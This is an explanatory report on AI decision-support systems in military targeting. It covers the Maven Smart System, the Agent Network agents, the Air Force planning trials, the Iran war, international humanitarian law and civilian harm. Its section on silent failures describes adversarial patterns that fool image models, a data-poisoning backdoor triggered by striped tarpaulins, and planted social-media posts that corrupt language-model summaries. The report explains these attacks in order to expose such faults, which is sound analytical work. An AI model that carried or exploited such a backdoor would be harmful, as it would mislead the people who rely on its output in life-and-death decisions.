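# AI Information Support for Life-and-Death Decisions in War: Stating Its Limits and Keeping Human Judgement

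## What does an AI decision-support system do in war, and whose decision does it serve?

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to present data, analyses, predictions or recommendations to a person who then decides. Armed forces use such systems for many purposes, including supply, maintenance and detention. The most consequential ones help people choose what to attack, when, and with which weapon. They draw on satellite images, sensor readings, social media posts and mobile phone signals, according to the April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in armed conflict. The software turns this material into an output that military staff can read, such as a marked image,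 a score, a summary, a ranked list or a proposed plan.

Militaries already use these tools in their ordinary work. The US military uses one of them, the Maven Smart System, in every regional command, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). When the United States began striking Iran in late February 2026, its forces hit more than 2,000 targets in about a week, 1,000 of them within the first 24 hours. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said it was using a range of AI tools to manage the data, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Managing data can be as simple as sorting reports, so this statement does not show that AI picked the targets.

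Computerised support is also older than AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The program follows a fixed rule, so the same inputs always give the same answer, and anyone who doubts the answer can check the formula. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large sets of data, which makes them more adaptable but also makes it hard to follow how they get from input to output, sometimes even for the people who built them.

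### Where support ends

The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a definition in international forums (Congressional Research Service, 2026). With a decision-support system, a person receives the output and decides whether to attack.

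Stewart and Hinds (2023), two ICRC advisers, write in *Algorithms of war* that decision-support systems do not make decisions but directly and often significantly influence the people who do. Nadibaidze and her colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software helps, and in some reported cases the software seems to have reduced the human role instead.

A program that ranks targets for an officer to consider could also pass its list straight to a weapon. The ICRC wants armed forces to rule out that connection wherever the weapon attacks people autonomously. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues that software that merges sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system and should be regulated as one. Current US policy concerns weapons. A U.S. Department of Defense directive,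 revised in January 2023, requires their design to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days.

American targeting doctrine is also changing. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report from June 2026, the Pentagon approved an unpublished revision in April. The revision describes humans initiating actions today and anticipates systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be true, since the official was describing the present and the AI-initiated systems are a future prospect. The border between advice and action depends on what people connect the software to and which tasks they keep for themselves, so it is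 not a fixed property of the technology.

### Five kinds of output

Outputs vary widely in how much they add to what a sensor or witness recorded. In an invented case, a walled compound near a coast has trucks in the yard.

| Kind of output | Example | What has to be true for it to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved record | A database entry from last March describes the compound as a food warehouse | The entry was correct in March, and nothing has changed since |
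| Detection | The software draws boxes around nine trucks in this morning's satellite image | The shapes in the boxes are trucks |
| Inference | The trucks belong to a unit that supplies missiles | The detection is right, and the evidence (routes, markings, phone signals) points to that unit and not to a grocer |
| Prediction | The trucks will leave after 3 a.m., and four civilians will be in the compound until then | The inference is right, and tonight will resemble the nights in the data |
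| Recommendation | Strike the loading bay at 2 a.m. with a small bomb | All of the above, and the software weighs speed, destruction and civilian harm as the commander would |

The outputs get further from observation down the table. An analyst who doubts a detection can look at the image, but has no equivalent way to check an inference. Nadibaidze and her colleagues describe systems that estimate a person's links to a terrorist organisation, or seniority within it, from that person's contacts with others. The sensor picked up a pattern of contact, and a person or a system concluded from it that someone was a member. A recommendation is even further from observation, because it contains a view about what is worth doing as well as a view about the world.

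A prediction is further from direct observation than a database record, but one based on two weeks of steady observation may deserve more trust than an entry that nobody has opened for three years. A single symbol on a digital map, such as "missile supply unit", may also combine an old record, a fresh detection and an inference without showing which is which. Once somebody saves an inference to a database, the next search will return it as a record.

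### How the software arrives at an output

Two kinds of AI model produce many of these outputs. An image classifier is a network of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on pictures that people have labelled ("truck", "tank", "bus"), gradually changing the numbers until the network's outputs match the labels. Given a new picture, the network converts the pixel values into a score for each label used in training, and the software displays the label with the highest score, often only if that score passes a threshold. A detector does the same for regions within an image, which produces the boxes around the trucks.

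Developers train a large language model on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. When an officer asks it to summarise forty reports on the compound, it calculates a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the summary is complete. The model produces true and false sentences by this same process, even when software gives it the forty reports to work from.

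### From the commander's aim to the damage report

A decision-support system's output enters a procedure that armed forces had long before AI. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides choosing and engaging targets into six phases, and a student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff sets out nearly the same six.

Targeting begins with the commander's aim, such as stopping missile launches from a stretch of coast for a week. Political authorities (in NATO, the North Atlantic Council) approve the broad classes of target. The commander sets out what the force is to achieve, within what limits, and how the staff will measure success.

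The second phase, target development, is mostly information work. Analysts study how the enemy's missile supply works as a system, then look for the places and units that keep it going. For each one they record identity, location, function, significance and a description. Intelligence staff check the accuracy of this material, and the check is coordinated at least one level of command above the task force. The candidate then goes to a validation board, which the commander or a delegate chairs with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. The compound may be placed on the target list, on a list of targets with restrictions, or on the no-strike list.

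NATO's doctrine explicitly cautions that calling something a "target" does not mean that anyone may lawfully attack it. Even after something is on the target list, a legal assessment must come before any engagement.

In the third phase, specialists calculate which weapon would work against the target, and certified analysts estimate the likely harm to civilians by modelling the weapon, the surroundings and the time of day. NATO uses the American method for this estimate, and under its doctrine the method is to "aid and not replace the judgement of the commander". In the fourth phase, the commander approves a final, prioritised list of targets, which is a formal order to subordinate units. Those units plan and carry out the attack in the fifth phase, and they should cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. In the sixth phase, the staff assess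 what the strike damaged, whether it had the intended effect, which civilians it harmed, and whether to strike again. They use these findings in the next round of targeting.

NATO calls this slower process deliberate targeting. If the trucks appear without warning this afternoon, the staff switch to dynamic targeting and have to fit any remaining development, validation and prioritisation into the current period of operations, typically 24 hours. The ICRC observes that advocates of decision-support systems advertise speed as one of the main benefits. Speed is presumably most useful in dynamic targeting, but the ICRC adds that faster operations can also raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation.

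Software can take part in every phase. Most of the uses that Nadibaidze and colleagues could document by September 2024 were at the middle and lower levels of command, where systems may help to detect, validate, nominate and rank targets. They found few details about use at the strategic level, where possible uses include war games and forecasts of an adversary's response.

### Who needs to know what

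Four people matter most along this route, and the same output serves each of them differently.

The intelligence analyst works closest to the evidence. For the compound, the analyst has to know what the sensor recorded and when, how credible each source is, and what else the trucks could be. The targeting officer ("targeteer" in NATO's vocabulary) has to connect the compound to the commander's aim. The officer judges whether its loss would interrupt the missile supply, which part of it is essential, and what a given weapon would do to that part and to the houses next door.

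A legal adviser needs the evidence that the compound is a military objective and the estimate of civilian harm, and can ask the intelligence staff for more information. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine for dynamic targets, the military lawyer considers whether the target data are sufficient and accurate, whether the strike would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and what protects friendly forces. The lawyer also helps make sure the right authority has approved the strike.

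The commander decides, with advice from the lawyer. NATO's doctrine makes commanders responsible for targeting, and the revised American doctrine also leaves them responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever automated tool they use. A commander with dozens of targets to consider cannot study every image, and so needs a short summary of the staff's conclusions, including how sure the staff are and what they could not find out. This reliance on summaries is a weak point, because the person with the most authority may see the least of the evidence. Nine boxes on an image can become "missile supply unit, nine vehicles" in an analyst's summary and then one line on a list.

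### The law that the decision has to satisfy

The main treaty is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It contains three rules that any decision to attack must follow.

The principle of distinction, in Articles 48, 51 and 52, limits attacks to combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

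The proportionality rule in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2) forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

The rule of precautions in Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive.

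The United States and Iran signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign it. The three rules still bind these states as customary law, which applies whether or not a state has joined a treaty, but there is disagreement about the details. One disputed detail is how to treat doubt about whether an object is civilian, which bears directly on AI because an output that is probably right still leaves some doubt. Under NATO's 2021 doctrine, a normally civilian object is presumed not to be contributing to military action if there is doubt. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that one might demand more certainty than combat allows. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

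There is much less disagreement about who must comply with the law. In the ICRC's view, the law binds the humans who use a system, not the system itself, and the people who plan, decide upon or carry out an attack must each determine whether it is lawful. Stewart and Hinds quote the Pentagon's manual to the same effect, that persons must comply with the law of war and weapons need not make legal determinations. A legal determination here is a person's decision about whether a planned attack is lawful. It requires both facts and judgement, and software can contribute far more to the facts.

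The decision belongs to the commander and the others who plan and carry out the attack, however much of the preparation a machine has done. How well the machine serves them depends first on whether it gives them better information or only more of it. It also depends on whether the wording of an output makes clear how far a claim goes beyond what anyone observed. The hardest question is what must remain a matter of human judgement, and what a person must do, beyond pressing "approve", to exercise that judgement.

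## How can AI give commanders more information, and better information?

AI can give a headquarters more information by helping its staff read more reports and find more objects in more images, and do both faster. It can also make the information better, meaning more accurate, more current or more relevant to the decision. Most published figures are about quantity.

Quantity and quality overlap. If a commander wants to know whether trucks are still in a compound, an image from ten minutes ago is better than one from last Tuesday, so speed can improve quality. Speed also frees people for other work. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. That is a rough estimate from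 someone who helped to build Maven. Even if it is right, the effect on quality depends largely on how staff use the time they save. Checking claims more carefully should improve quality, but processing more targets may not.

More information can also leave a commander no better off. Errors grow with volume. If software draws boxes around trucks and gets one in ten wrong, 50 boxes a day will include five false trucks, which two analysts can probably find. At 5,000 boxes a day, the same two analysts would have to find 500. Ten reports that call the compound a food warehouse are also worth little more than one if all ten repeat last March's database entry. And much of the new information may be irrelevant. If the commander needs to know whether the enemy has a second missile depot, a thousand more truck detections may not help.

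Commanders struggled to get usable information before AI. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, reports that the US Army found commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need to decide, because their staffs present unrefined data instead of usable conclusions. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), a former naval intelligence officer writes that the ability to see farther and hit faster greatly increases the information a military has to process.

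During a live American raid in Project Maven's early years, one of its algorithms detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But more than half of Maven's detections in that period were wrong, according to a Lawfare article that draws on a history of the project by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson.

### How the tools add information

Armed forces need object detection because they collect far more pictures than people can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Object detection software can go through all of them and mark what a person should check. Its accuracy depends on how closely its training pictures resemble the new ones. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the American models were not adapted to snow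 or to tanks. US staff gathered more satellite images, pressed technology companies to retrain the models overnight, and began to find the tanks on the road to Kyiv (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*).

*GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, lists accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance among Maven's achievements. The agency has produced the Pentagon's vision models, so it is judging its own product. After Ukraine, readers would also want to know where and in what season it made the comparison.

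Fusion puts the feeds from different sensors on one map, where analysts can compare them. Many military sensors produce data in incompatible formats, so analysts used to move between disconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. A radar return, a drone image and a radio signal from the same yard in the same hour are stronger evidence together than any one of them alone, but only if the sources are independent and the times really match.

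Software can also link records about a place or person. For the compound, it might bring up the March entry, a property record, and the movements of a phone that has been there twice. Linking probably improves the information most when the records disagree, because the staff then learn that there is a conflict to resolve. Large language models extend this kind of search. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that the models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns across time.

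Getting the records is often the harder part. In a 2026 study of two other military tasks, ammunition resupply and daily air mission planning, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that the main obstacle was access to data, not software development. Much of the data existed only in individual units, often in PowerPoint slides or spreadsheets that no other unit used.

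Translation and summary bring existing information to people who could not otherwise use it. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a congressional committee in May 2026 that his troops used AI "bots" during the Iran war to convert top secret intelligence to the lower "secret" classification within seconds. This made it easier to share with drone operators, according to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). The conversion presumably removed some detail, such as how the information was obtained, so an operator would know more than before but less than the analyst. There is less public evidence about translation. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress about planned regional computing centres that would adapt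 models to local dialects in intercepted communications.

Some tools generate courses of action, which are plans that set out which forces will do what, when and by which route. The software takes in the commander's intent and the available aircraft, weapons and fuel, then searches for combinations that satisfy all the constraints. For example, a bomber might approach a target from several directions, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling or jamming. A longer list is useful if it includes a good plan that the staff would have missed.

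Finally, AI could refine the models that staff already use to estimate what a weapon would do to its target and to everything nearby. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that Lauren Spink of the nonprofit Center for Civilians in Conflict sees room for AI to better account for local building materials, terrain, and damage to civilian infrastructure. Harm from infrastructure damage is hard to estimate because it can spread. A bomb that cuts a power line may stop a water pump across town and leave a hospital without water. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes civilian infrastructure in cities as deeply interconnected, and notes that AI decision-support systems increasingly shape how armed forces anticipate harm to it.

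### The Maven Smart System

The best-known system that combines these functions grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data company, took over as the main industry partner. Cukor also wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot, get its coordinates and target it. This idea became the Maven Smart System.

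In 2024 US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources, including satellite and drone imagery, radar and intercepted signals. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The software shows the user a map with live feeds and puts a yellow box around each possible target. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a box and the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike that target, with the time to strike, distance and fuel for each. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Stanley has said that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

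Maven had 20,000 active users in May 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025), and Stanley put the number at more than 50,000 a year later. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of analytical rigour. This is plausible because, as CSIS describes, users can review and correct the AI's labels, but CSIS cites no measurement of rigour.

Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, was part of Maven when the Iran war began. Accounts of its role vary. Central Command's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, would not name any tools, but he told a Bloomberg reporter that AI does the initial screening of incoming data so that analysts can concentrate on verification and higher-level analysis. He also said that AI does not make targeting decisions. People familiar with the operations told the same reporter that Claude had become central to the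 operations.

Maven suggested hundreds of targets, issued precise coordinates for them and ranked them by importance, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised by The Decoder. The Decoder also cites a *Guardian* report that the system recommends weapons, based partly on how many are in stock and how well they have worked on similar targets, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal basis for an attack. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that after an attack, the combined system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

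These accounts are compatible if the vision models found objects and Claude helped staff to question, sort and rank the results. Manson describes roughly this division, in which the language models sped up the steps that lead to a decision but did not find targets in images. Still, "screening data" understates the role of software that ranks targets, because a ranking is already a recommendation. There appears to be no public figure for how many suggestions officers rejected, or how many were wrong.

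The model inside Maven is also changing. Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of Claude, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave contractors six months to stop working with it. What officers learned in Iran about Claude's strengths and weaknesses may not be true of its replacement.

### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents for targeting and battle management. An agent is software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, such as running a scheduled search (Defense One, 2026). The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, are building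 the network with the Pentagon's AI office and the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe.

In the Maven demonstrations, a person looks at the map and selects something. Agent Network is meant to monitor continuously, without being prompted. If trucks arrive at the compound at 3 a.m., an agent might detect them while the night shift is busy with something else, which would give the commander more current information. The agents would also influence which developments the commander hears about, and they would deliver options, which are further removed from what was observed than a yellow box around a truck.

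The Pentagon's announcement says that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets. The announcement promises rigorous testing but reports no results.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most quoted evidence for Maven comes from CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), for which a research team interviewed members of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Pentagon staff and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The Corps had refined Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practise finding, checking, prioritising and firing at targets. The exercises start with basic simulations and end with live rounds fired at practice targets.

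A targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes this as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but the comparison is of staff numbers rather than time.

Probasco, who was studying how the Corps developed the software, deliberately left out operational details, so readers cannot check how the two cells were scored. The 2003 cell was also at war, while the later one was firing at practice targets. The result is good evidence that far fewer people can run the process, but the comparison found equal performance, not better, and did not include civilian harm.

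The same study reports that Army leaders hope units will one day make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Counting those decisions would be much easier than showing that they were high-quality.

### The planning trials at Nellis

The U.S. Air Force has tested AI planning tools against people in a series of experiments called DASH, run with a squadron from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. In the second experiment, in 2025, human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the AI tools were about 400 times as fast.

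Some of the plans would not have worked. A general on the project said that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports more favourably that accuracy was on a par with human performance. Both accounts may be right, since people make flawed plans too. The article also reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 plans per problem, far more than any commander could read, so a person or another program would have to discard nearly all of them.

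The third trial, in September 2025, compared AI tools with American, Canadian and British personnel on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own report.

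This trial scored quality as well as speed, so it is better evidence than a count of plans. But it compares the best machine with typical human performance. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives the number of plans the percentages are based on.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave Breaking Defense several other caveats. The organisers had deliberately taken the human participants outside their normal training, put them under time pressure and used unclassified approximations of the networks and data they knew. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which the people often forgot or misremembered. The company behind the 97% tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative passages so that its software could use them. The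 one-minute figure does not include that work, which somebody in a war would have to do with incomplete and changing intelligence.

These caveats explain part of the gap, but it still matters. Officers in a real war also face unfamiliar problems under stress, and software that stores every missile's range would help them. One participant called some of the outputs "80% solutions" and a good starting point, but Ohlund thought none of the tools was ready for operational use.

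"Viable and tactically valid" is also a narrow standard, meaning roughly that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces. A plan to bomb the compound could meet it even if the trucks belong to a grocer. The trial tested only the generation of courses of action, which is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan that a force can carry out.

### The pace of strikes in Iran

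The number of targets in the Iran war rose from 1,000 in the first 24 hours to more than 13,000 by the 38th day. The average was about 340 a day, so the first day was far from typical. Staff had presumably developed many of that day's targets before the war.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the opening attack as nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003. CSIS describes the 1,000 targets as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. These comparisons use different baselines, and neither isolates AI's contribution. The number of targets a force can hit in a day also depends on its aircraft, missiles and crews, and on the enemy's ability to stop them.

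Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the question was no longer whether the technology works. His statement contains no figures on accuracy or civilian harm. For a commander, the technology works only if the targets are what the staff believed them to be, and destroying them helps achieve the commander's aim without excessive harm to civilians. The White House said all the targets were legitimate military targets. The *New York Times* and other outlets reported the destruction of civilian facilities, and a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, though it is unclear whether AI played any part in that strike.

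A fast campaign can also be aimed at the wrong things. In her interview with Bateman, Manson gives the example of Russia, which did not sufficiently assess Ukraine's will to fight before invading. Detecting more trucks would not have corrected that mistake. In her view, the hard part is now deciding what to ask of AI, and people have to make that decision.

The war in Gaza raises the darker possibility that a supply of new targets keeps up the pace of an attack that would otherwise slow down. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites a *Washington Post* investigation which found that Israel's military used AI tools to generate targets after it had exhausted a list compiled over years before the war. The military reportedly also raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept per high-level Hamas operative from one to 15. It says that human analysts make the final decisions and that those decisions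 comply with the law. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) discusses these systems' potential contribution to the extremely high number of civilian casualties. That contribution is difficult to separate from the effect of the higher threshold, which people chose, but having more targets can add to the harm that a higher threshold allows.

### Using AI to protect civilians

The same techniques can help prevent civilian deaths. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) used an analysis of several thousand real incidents to identify how military operations harm civilians, then looked for uses of AI that would address the causes. Their proposals apply at particular points in the targeting process.

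People preparing a strike can fixate on the target and miss a family walking past, so software could watch the surrounding area and alert them when someone enters it. It could compare the image used to estimate civilian harm with a newer one and point out changes, such as two more cars parked beside the building. It could also warn a drone crew when a civilian car has replaced the vehicle they were following on the screen. Maps of normal civilian movement would help staff choose an hour when the street is empty.

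Another proposal is for AI to recognise protective emblems such as the red cross and red crescent. Australia's armed forces have shown in field experiments that this is useful. An emblem gives staff a reason to stop and look again, but it does not settle whether a site is legally protected, since a site can lose its protection and a dishonest party can misuse the symbol.

A false alarm from one of these tools usually just wastes some time, whereas software that mistakes something else for a truck can contribute to a wrongful attack. Imperfect software is therefore easier to justify for warning about civilians, as long as nobody treats the absence of an alert as proof that no civilians are there.

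Palantir has built a tool that searches for civilian sites around a proposed target. The customer decides how far from the target to search, how many checks to make and which data to use, though the data always include the No Strike List, a worldwide register of certain civilian facilities. That list can be out of date, so Palantir suggests adding phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid organisations. If a nearby building became a clinic last month, for example, an aid worker's report might be the only record of it. Separate AI tools can look for civilians who are only passing through, and a user confirms or rejects each finding before it enters the check.

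Software that ranks weapons could also help commanders meet their duty under Article 57 to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm. It could compare the civilian harm expected from using a smaller bomb, using a different fuse or attacking at a later hour. The published descriptions of Maven mention speed, distance, fuel, stockpiles and past performance as criteria for recommending a weapon. They do not mention expected civilian harm, though the staff's separate estimate may supply it.

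Some experienced officers doubt that such tools suit every war. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, calls them very useful but does not expect to use them against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where he imagines thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. A Pentagon official told the same magazine that speed greatly increases the risk to civilians, and that anything that reduces the harm even slightly is worth considering. The official's argument seems stronger the more automatic the checks are, because automatic checks would add little delay.

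No published study appears to have measured whether any of these tools reduced civilian casualties in combat. The evidence consists of an analysis of past incidents, field experiments with emblems, and demonstrations by a company that sells the software. Lewis and Ilachinski wrote in 2022 that they had not seen militaries seeking to field capabilities in order to reduce civilian harm.

A proper test would compare similar strikes planned with and without a given tool, with investigators establishing the harm afterwards. It would also need a count of the strikes, because better information might persuade commanders to approve attacks they would once have refused, so the harm from each strike could fall while the total harm rose. Deptula recalls that in 2015, during the campaign against Islamic State in Syria, approval of a target could take more than 45 days because some targets required complete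 certainty that no civilian would be harmed.

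## What can the system get wrong without anyone noticing?

Some faults in a decision-support system are obvious, such as a blank map or a summary that stops mid-sentence. Others leave the output looking normal. For example, software that ranks targets from bad records still runs smoothly and produces a list that looks just like one made from good records.

A user can catch such a fault only if the output shows some sign of it or somebody checks the output against something else.

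### Old records and missing ones

A record that was correct when it was entered can become outdated. Suppose a missile unit left the walled compound last year and a grocer rented it. Nobody updated the database, so the software still marks the compound with a military symbol, which looks the same as the symbol for a site that an analyst checked this morning. A date beside the symbol would show how old the information is but not whether anything has changed, since an entry about a bridge may stay correct for decades and one about a rented warehouse may be wrong within a month.

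Missing data is hard to spot. If an aid worker's report of a new clinic goes into a system that the targeting software does not read, an officer's search for nearby civilian sites returns nothing. The officer would get the same result if someone had walked the whole street and found no clinic. It would help if the software listed the sources it searched and how recent each one was, but it cannot list a source that nobody told its developers about.

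### Unfamiliar pictures

An image classifier trained only on trucks, tanks and buses will usually label a combine harvester as one of those, sometimes with a high confidence score. An analyst can't tell from the label that the training images included no harvesters. An object the software misses is even harder to notice, because there is no box around it for a sceptical analyst to question.

In older Pentagon data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times. Bloomberg published those figures in 2024, so they do not describe today's models, but they show how much conditions can matter. An analyst who learned on clear days how far to trust Maven's yellow boxes would see the same boxes in a dust storm, when they deserved about half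 as much trust.

The analyst can see the dust, but a new sensor or an unfamiliar local make of truck may be just as damaging and much harder to notice. Developers can add a second program that measures how far a new picture differs from the training pictures and warns the user when the difference is large. That program will make mistakes too, but it can alert the user to some faults they would otherwise miss.

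### An enemy who wants the output to be wrong

Armies used camouflage and decoys long before AI. A Ukrainian source named Matviyuk told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He was talking about weapons, but camouflage also hides targets from a detector that only advises, and the output does not show what the detector missed. With a decoy, the detector makes the opposite error and marks an inflatable launcher as real with high confidence. A heat sensor might expose the decoy, unless the enemy has put a heater inside.

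An opponent who has a copy of an image model, or of a similar one, can search for a pattern that, when painted on a truck, makes the model label it "bus" while any person would still see a truck. A commander who reads only the list of labels will miss the error, which an analyst would catch at once by opening the picture.

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data from which a model learns. For example, the attacker might add several hundred pictures of missile launchers under blue-striped tarpaulins to the training set, labelled "bus". The finished model works normally until a launcher appears under a blue-striped tarpaulin, which it then labels "bus". Nothing in the output shows the fault, and the usual accuracy test misses it because the test pictures contain no such tarpaulins. Developers have the best chance of finding it by checking where the training pictures came from and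 who could have changed them.

An attacker can also corrupt the model's input without altering the model. If people plant false posts about a troop movement on local social media, a language model may include the movement in its summary of the day's reports. If the summary links each claim to its source, the user can discover the error, but only by following the link and doubting the posts.

### Stand-ins for things nobody can observe

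Software that infers membership of an armed group from a person's contacts relies on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what nobody can observe. The software can measure the proxy perfectly and still mislead its user. For example, it may correctly record that a man phones three missile officers every day, but he could be their colleague or someone who delivers their food.

The wording of the output affects whether the user can see this fault. "Probable member" hides the fact that the system inferred membership from phone calls, whereas "phoned three known officers 40 times in a month" lets the user consider other explanations, such as lunch deliveries.

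Testing may not expose a bad proxy. Developers need examples of known members to train and test the software, and these may be people analysts suspected in the past. The software then learns to reproduce the analysts' suspicions, and it scores well for doing so when tested against the same list.

Bias against a group of people often begins with uneven data. Suppose an army has watched one district much more closely than the others. Its residents appear in more records, so the software finds more links between them and known fighters. It then scores them as more likely to be fighters, even if they are no more likely to be than anyone else. A model trained on few pictures of women farming, or of the clothes people wear in one region, may also make more mistakes about those people.

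A tool that mistakes civilians for fighters more often in one group than in others exposes that group to more wrongful attacks. People can detect this bias only by comparing error rates across groups, because a single biased output looks like any other. The comparison requires knowing who really was a fighter in many cases. Armed forces seldom have that information, and after a strike they may never get it.

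### When one tool feeds the next

An error in one tool can also pass unnoticed through the others. Suppose a detector labels a grocer's van as a military truck. A fusion tool turns the label into a symbol on the map, a ranking tool counts the symbol and moves the compound up its priority list, and a language model writes that military vehicles are present at a high-priority site. Each tool after the first has done its job correctly. Their agreement may reassure the officer, although they all depend on the detector's mistaken label.

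Small error rates add up when each tool works from the previous tool's output. If each of four tools gives the right result 95% of the time when its input is right, and none of them corrects a wrong input, the final output is right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). A user who knows only that the last tool is 95% accurate will trust the result too much. Users can find the error from the final output only if the software links each statement to the image or report behind it and someone follows those links back.

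### The strike on the school in Minab

Several of these faults occurred together on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. Two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Counts differ, and Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults.

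The fullest public account of how it happened is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. In interviews, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry described an accumulation of small failures. All of them asked for anonymity, and the inquiry was unpublished when the article appeared on 21 September, so outsiders cannot yet check these accounts against its findings.

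Experts on the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. They ruled out a stray missile and damage from the attack on the base next door. The mistake therefore appears to have been in what people believed about the building.

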